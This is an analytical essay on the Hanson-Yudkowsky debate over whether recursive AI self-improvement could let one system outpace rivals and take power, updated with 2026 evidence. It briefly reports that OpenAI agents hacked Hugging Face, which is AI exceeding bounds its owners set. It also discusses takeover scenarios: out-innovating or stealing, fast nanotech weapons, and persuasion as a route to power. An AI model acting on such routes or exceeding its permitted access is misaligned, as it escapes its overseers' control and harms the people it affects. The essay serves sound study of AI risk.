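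*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number, by analogy with the reproduction number of an epidemic, that is above 1 when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle of development. The speed of progress alone cannot show whether the number is above 1. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1 if a lot of money and people are coming in from outside, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. A laboratory could learn more by randomly giving some of its research teams a stronger model than others and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues include a randomised trial of this kind among the data they would most like AI companies to provide.

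## Whether one system would outrun the rest and gain power

Even if AI research begins to speed itself up, every laboratory might speed up together. In Hanson's parody, the better person leaves everyone else behind and then uses general skill to gain wealth, win office or conquer others. Hanson gave most of his reasons for doubting these two steps after 2011.

Hanson described the scenario in detail in *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", which are human minds scanned and run on computers. Muehlhauser (2016) reprints the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In it, one AI and a small supporting team begin with a tiny share of the world's resources. The team finds a big improvement in the AI's architecture, which helps them find several more. Soon the AI is better at innovating or stealing than the rest of the world combined, and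 within days to months it takes over, while everyone else, including other AIs, is also innovating and guarding against theft. Hanson thought it sounded like a comic-book plot about a super-villain.

A project that starts with a millionth of the world's resources would have to double them about 20 times to match the rest of the world, even if the rest of the world didn't grow. At one doubling a year, that would take 20 years, which would give rivals plenty of time to respond. To catch up in two months, the project would have to double its resources every three days.

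### Why Hanson expected gains to spread

Hanson relied mainly on the history of innovation. He told Hanania that the speed and energy efficiency of locomotives rose fairly steadily, with an occasional jump, because most improvements were small and a few were large. He thought the largest innovations ever were those behind the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Even these sped up growth across the whole world economy rather than in one tiny part of it. A local explosion needs an innovation at least that large inside a single system.

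In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 2022), Hanson added that progress is often "lumpy" in a narrow technology but smoother across a broad category such as energy or transport. Mental tasks are an even broader category. He also repeated his old joke, doubting that "betterness" has a lumpy essence that a few breakthroughs could capture.

Jumps in different technologies average out only if they are independent. If a hundred unrelated technologies each jump at random, their average varies a tenth as much as any one of them. But a better way of training language models improves programming, translation and mathematics at the same time, so the jumps in those abilities don't average out. Hanson's argument is therefore weaker for a technology in which many abilities share one training process.

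*The Age of Em* lists fifteen reasons for doubt in one sentence. Several concern research, where Hanson held that most progress does not come from a few geniuses and that society underfunds research, but not vastly. One reader complained that the works Hanson cited supported much weaker claims than his, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Another reader, the AI writer J. Storrs Hall, described a feedback loop across the AI field rather than a local one. Once AI starts to work, money and talent pour in, results improve, and the better results attract more money. Hall based this on what happened in aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris. The AI boom of the 2020s has looked much like this.

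### The case for gains that stay in one place

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that improvements would compound inside one system because they would be hard to transfer to others. An AI that improves its own source code can use the change at once, whereas an AI with different code would first have to translate it. Learned knowledge would be hard to transfer even between AIs of the same design. If two of them each saw an apple and built their own concepts around it, he thought, they would in effect think in different languages. Hanson replied that new technologies begin in many forms and then converge, which makes sharing easier.

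Hanson's history is also open to dispute. In *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a LessWrong discussion of a later restatement of his position, one commenter pointed out that each of his three great leaps began in a small place. Humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in East Africa, farming began among at most a million people in Mesopotamia, and industry began among a few million in Britain. Each group, or its way of life, then displaced nearly all the others. This is a good reply to the claim that the whole world sped up together, which is true only over a long enough period. But these takeovers lasted generations or millennia, and the winners were large populations with no common plan.

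Hanson had also argued that an AI able to overpower everyone would have to be extremely good at managing its internal coordination problems, as a giant firm must. A second commenter answered that training adjusts every part of a neural network toward one objective, and that no chief executive can do the same with employees. That may explain how the parts of one network work together, but it doesn't show that thousands of copies working on separate projects would cooperate equally well.

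### Scoring the debate in 2023

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor scored the predictions Hanson and Yudkowsky had made in their collected debate. To avoid cherry-picking, the reviewer used only that text and considered only questions on which strong evidence had since emerged. The reviewer then judged whose view would have made the outcomes less surprising.

Five questions seemed to have fairly clear answers. Yudkowsky won on Cyc and on whether AI would arrive before brain emulations. Hanson had thought emulations were slightly more likely to come first. The reviewer gave this second result little weight because both men had been very unsure about dates.

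Hanson won the other three, on the importance of computing power, the sharing of knowledge and the sharing of improvements. The last two bear directly on local gains. On sharing knowledge, AI designs had converged on neural networks, and mostly on one type, the transformer. Engineers routinely reused what one network had learned in another, and could merge some related image models by averaging their parameters. On sharing improvements, a better transformer would help with speech, images and text, whoever invented it.

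The second half of the review covers predictions that are harder to score, including those about how much an AI needs the knowledge humans have accumulated. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that centuries of expertise were worth little. Hanson answered that he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without human knowledge. Language models, which are far more general, learn from a large share of everything people have written. The reviewer leaned towards Hanson but thought neither man had been clear enough to claim victory.

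Yudkowsky also said later that GPT-3 had vindicated him. He said it had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even he had argued for, while Hanson had not thought such a system should exist. He remembered pointing out in the debate that humans design cars without having a brain region for it. The reviewer searched the book for this argument and did not find it, though the book does contain Yudkowsky's claim that about ten insights might take AI from below human level to above it. The reviewer thought progress had looked more like Hanson's steady accumulation of small improvements.

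The verdict was that Hanson had probably done a little better, or about equally well if Cyc is weighted very heavily.

Readers disputed several of these judgments. One thought Hanson's view implied that each skill would need its own engineering, so deep learning could not work, and that this was why he admired Cyc. That criticism fits his 2008 defence of Cyc better than his 2011 remarks about applying old methods with more hardware. Others attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 mostly to computing power rather than to many small changes.

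Another reader thought Yudkowsky was right about sharing knowledge, since companies mostly train each new model from scratch and reuse nothing from the old one. Others added that networks' parameters can be averaged only if the networks share a starting point and their early training. This objection means Hanson was only partly right. Knowledge passes between language models mainly as text, and improvements pass between laboratories mainly as papers, code and people who change jobs. A company can withhold its papers and code. Yudkowsky expected incompatible designs to keep gains local, but secrecy now matters more, and *The Age of Em* had listed it among the scenario's requirements.

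The reviewer had noted that AIs were not yet capable enough as agents to exchange knowledge themselves. As of December 2026, they work in teams and pass text and code to one another, which further supports Hanson. Emulating a human brain is still a distant prospect, while AI has advanced enormously, so Yudkowsky's win on that question counts for more than it did.

Recent evidence also favours Yudkowsky on a question the reviewer left open. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could match humans at a job like biology research without building a system that could learn many other jobs too. The leading models of 2026 are general in this way, and even specialised products have only a short lead over them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that forecasting startups' systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six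 months behind those systems. Hanson had pictured AIs in 2022 as roughly as specialised as human workers, with firms distinguished by the tasks their systems do. Together, these changes probably erase Hanson's small overall lead, though he still has the better record on whether gains spread.

### How far capability had spread by December 2026

In October 2026 two companies separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science had assumed. It held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying many logical conditions at once, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and dated the core algorithm to 16 October, when an internal Claude model found it with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation*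 (2026) that outside researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Neither company was far enough ahead to have such a discovery to itself. The best open-weight models trail the leading ones by some months, so anyone with the necessary chips can run a model close to the recent frontier. Hanson expected roughly this pattern, with several suppliers of similar ability.

It is less comforting than it looks, for two reasons. The leading laboratories hold stronger models than they have released, including the one that found Anthropic's algorithm, so a comparison of public products can miss a private lead. And a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If the leader's software doubles in efficiency every D months and a rival is L months behind on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of

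2^(L/D)

A developer with a six-month lead is 1.4 times as efficient as its rivals if efficiency doubles once a year, 64 times if it doubles every month, and about 67 million times if it doubles every week. A lag that now separates close competitors could therefore give the leader an overwhelming advantage if progress sped up. Rivals could prevent this by copying faster, perhaps with AI's help, but they would have to shorten the lag roughly in proportion to the doubling time.

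The absence of a local explosion so far is only weak evidence about more capable systems. Those who expect one mostly expect it after AI can do nearly all AI research, and people still do much of that work. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a local explosion will ever happen, and a 90 percent chance that, even if one is coming, we would see nothing by the end of 2026. Seeing nothing by then should lower their 10 percent estimate only to about 9.1 percent.

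The evidence is stronger against the version of the story in which a single superhuman machine appears without warning. Several companies have spent years openly building very capable systems. If one of them does pull ahead, it will do so in a crowded field that governments and competitors are already watching.

### From ability to power

Hanson doubted that thinking alone could quickly make anyone rich, win an election or build an army, because learning how the world works takes data and time. He told Hanania that most firms that tried machine learning found they had too little data for it.

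Hanson thought nanotechnology, here meaning machines that place individual atoms, appears so often in stories of sudden takeover because building tank factories takes years. A takeover within a week requires a weapon that can be designed by calculation and that grows very fast. If the design also requires laboratory experiments, the takeover would take much longer. Even with such machines, the AI gains a great advantage only if nobody else has them. Similarly, he said that because hedge funds already use AI, a newcomer would have to be much better than all of them to get rich.

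Hanson expected competition to limit what AIs could do to people, as it limits employers and armies today, because a smart AI would face other smart AIs and people would have AI advisers. In a 2023 essay excerpted in *Linkpost What Are Reasonable AI Fears by Robin Hanson 2023*, he treated most fears of AI as fears of losing to it at "familiar games of economic and political power". His argument about competition assumes that no AI is far ahead, so it adds little reassurance if one is.

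AI already outperforms people at persuasion, which is one route to power. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Hanson's better person uses similar skills to win over voters and investors. But if both sides in an election can use similar systems, much of the advantage cancels out, so persuasive AI would be more dangerous if one group had a large private lead than if everyone had the same ability.

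The effect on the whole economy is much less striking. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen by 2.1 percent over the year, at the low end of its range for the previous two years. One explanation, from Jones (2026) in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, is that many tasks depend on one another, so the ones that slow humans still perform hold back the rest.

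The arithmetic is the same as for Engelbart's tools. If AI instantly did tasks that take up 30 percent of workers' hours, and nothing else changed, output per hour would rise by 43 percent and then stop rising. Spread over ten years, that gain would be about 3.6 percent a year, a historic boom but far short of an explosion. Jones thinks that growth in US income per person, which has averaged about 2 percent a year for 150 years, could pass 5 percent if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links.

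Other economists expect faster change. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports Anton Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. The two forecasts are compatible because Korinek's depends on full automation, and people still do some of the research. Both economists now work at Anthropic. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says one of the biggest open questions in forecasting is the gap between AI's performance on clean, well-specified work and on messy work.

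*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the Singularity has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again, but he still unloads the dishwasher. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) likewise separates the prediction that AI will soon improve itself from the predictions that it will quickly become superintelligent and that it will then transform the world. Slow productivity growth is evidence mainly about the last prediction.

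It is also weak evidence about power. Hanson's own scenario allows the AI to advance by theft, and a system could steal money or take over computers without raising anyone's output per hour. In 2022 he observed that no current system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". Wiblin mentions that in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in is very far from a coup, but it is no longer safe to assume that AI agents stay within the bounds their owners set.

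### Hanson's later position

As of May 2022, language models had not changed Hanson's view that foom was possible but unlikely. In *Foom Update*, posted that month, he granted that simple architectures with huge numbers of parameters had done impressively well on a wide range of tasks. But he wrote that they had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and that the best was not much better than the second or third best. He thought advanced general AI was still so far away that recent systems offered only weak evidence about it. He also complained that too many people treated foom as the default future.

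The remark about self-improvement is out of date, since AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. But the one about close competitors is still accurate, at least for the systems that outsiders can see.

Hanson gave his most quoted figure a year later, in an interview with Hanania. Asked how likely it was that Yudkowsky was "completely right and our heads will explode sometime in the near future", he said less than 1 percent. When Hanania asked whether it was also below 0.1 percent, Hanson turned to whether this was the right time to work on the problem. He was estimating the chance that Yudkowsky's whole scenario would come true soon, not the chance of recursive self-improvement, of AI ever displacing humans, or of harm from AI in general. In the same interview, he predicted that artificial descendants would replace humans "relatively soon", with values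 that people today might dislike. In 2008 he had also given a figure below 1 percent, but for a different question, about a single hand-coded AI.

The words "near future" matter because Hanson expected AI to take a long time. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He told Hanania that ChatGPT was not close to doing most of what a human mind can do, and compared the excitement about it to earlier bursts, which had occurred roughly every 30 years. Progress since then has made his dates look much too late. Someone who shares his doubts about local gains but expects capable AI within a decade has no reason to adopt his figure unchanged.

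Hanson's view of timing also shaped his advice. He argued that people in the year 1500 could have done little to control twentieth-century organisations or weapons, so it made sense to save resources until the systems were concrete enough to study. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts his point about 1500 but denies that it applies today. Hanson had allowed an exception in the title of an earlier post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*. In the restatement discussed on LessWrong, he extrapolated from earlier economic transitions that the next would last about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal problems. One commenter objected that three past transitions are far too few to forecast the length of a fourth.

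By the autumn of 2026 Hanson was writing mostly about subjects other than foom. Most of the twelve posts he published between 18 September and 26 October concern morality and cultural change. One, "Don't Other AIs", begins by asking the chatbot Grok to summarise how people "other" one another, meaning how they treat some group as alien. Neither that post nor an estimate he posted in September about language models is a new estimate of foom. His median estimate was that 12 percent of voters in the 2028 US presidential election will consult a language model. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* calls this reasonable if it refers to people who are genuinely unsure how to vote.
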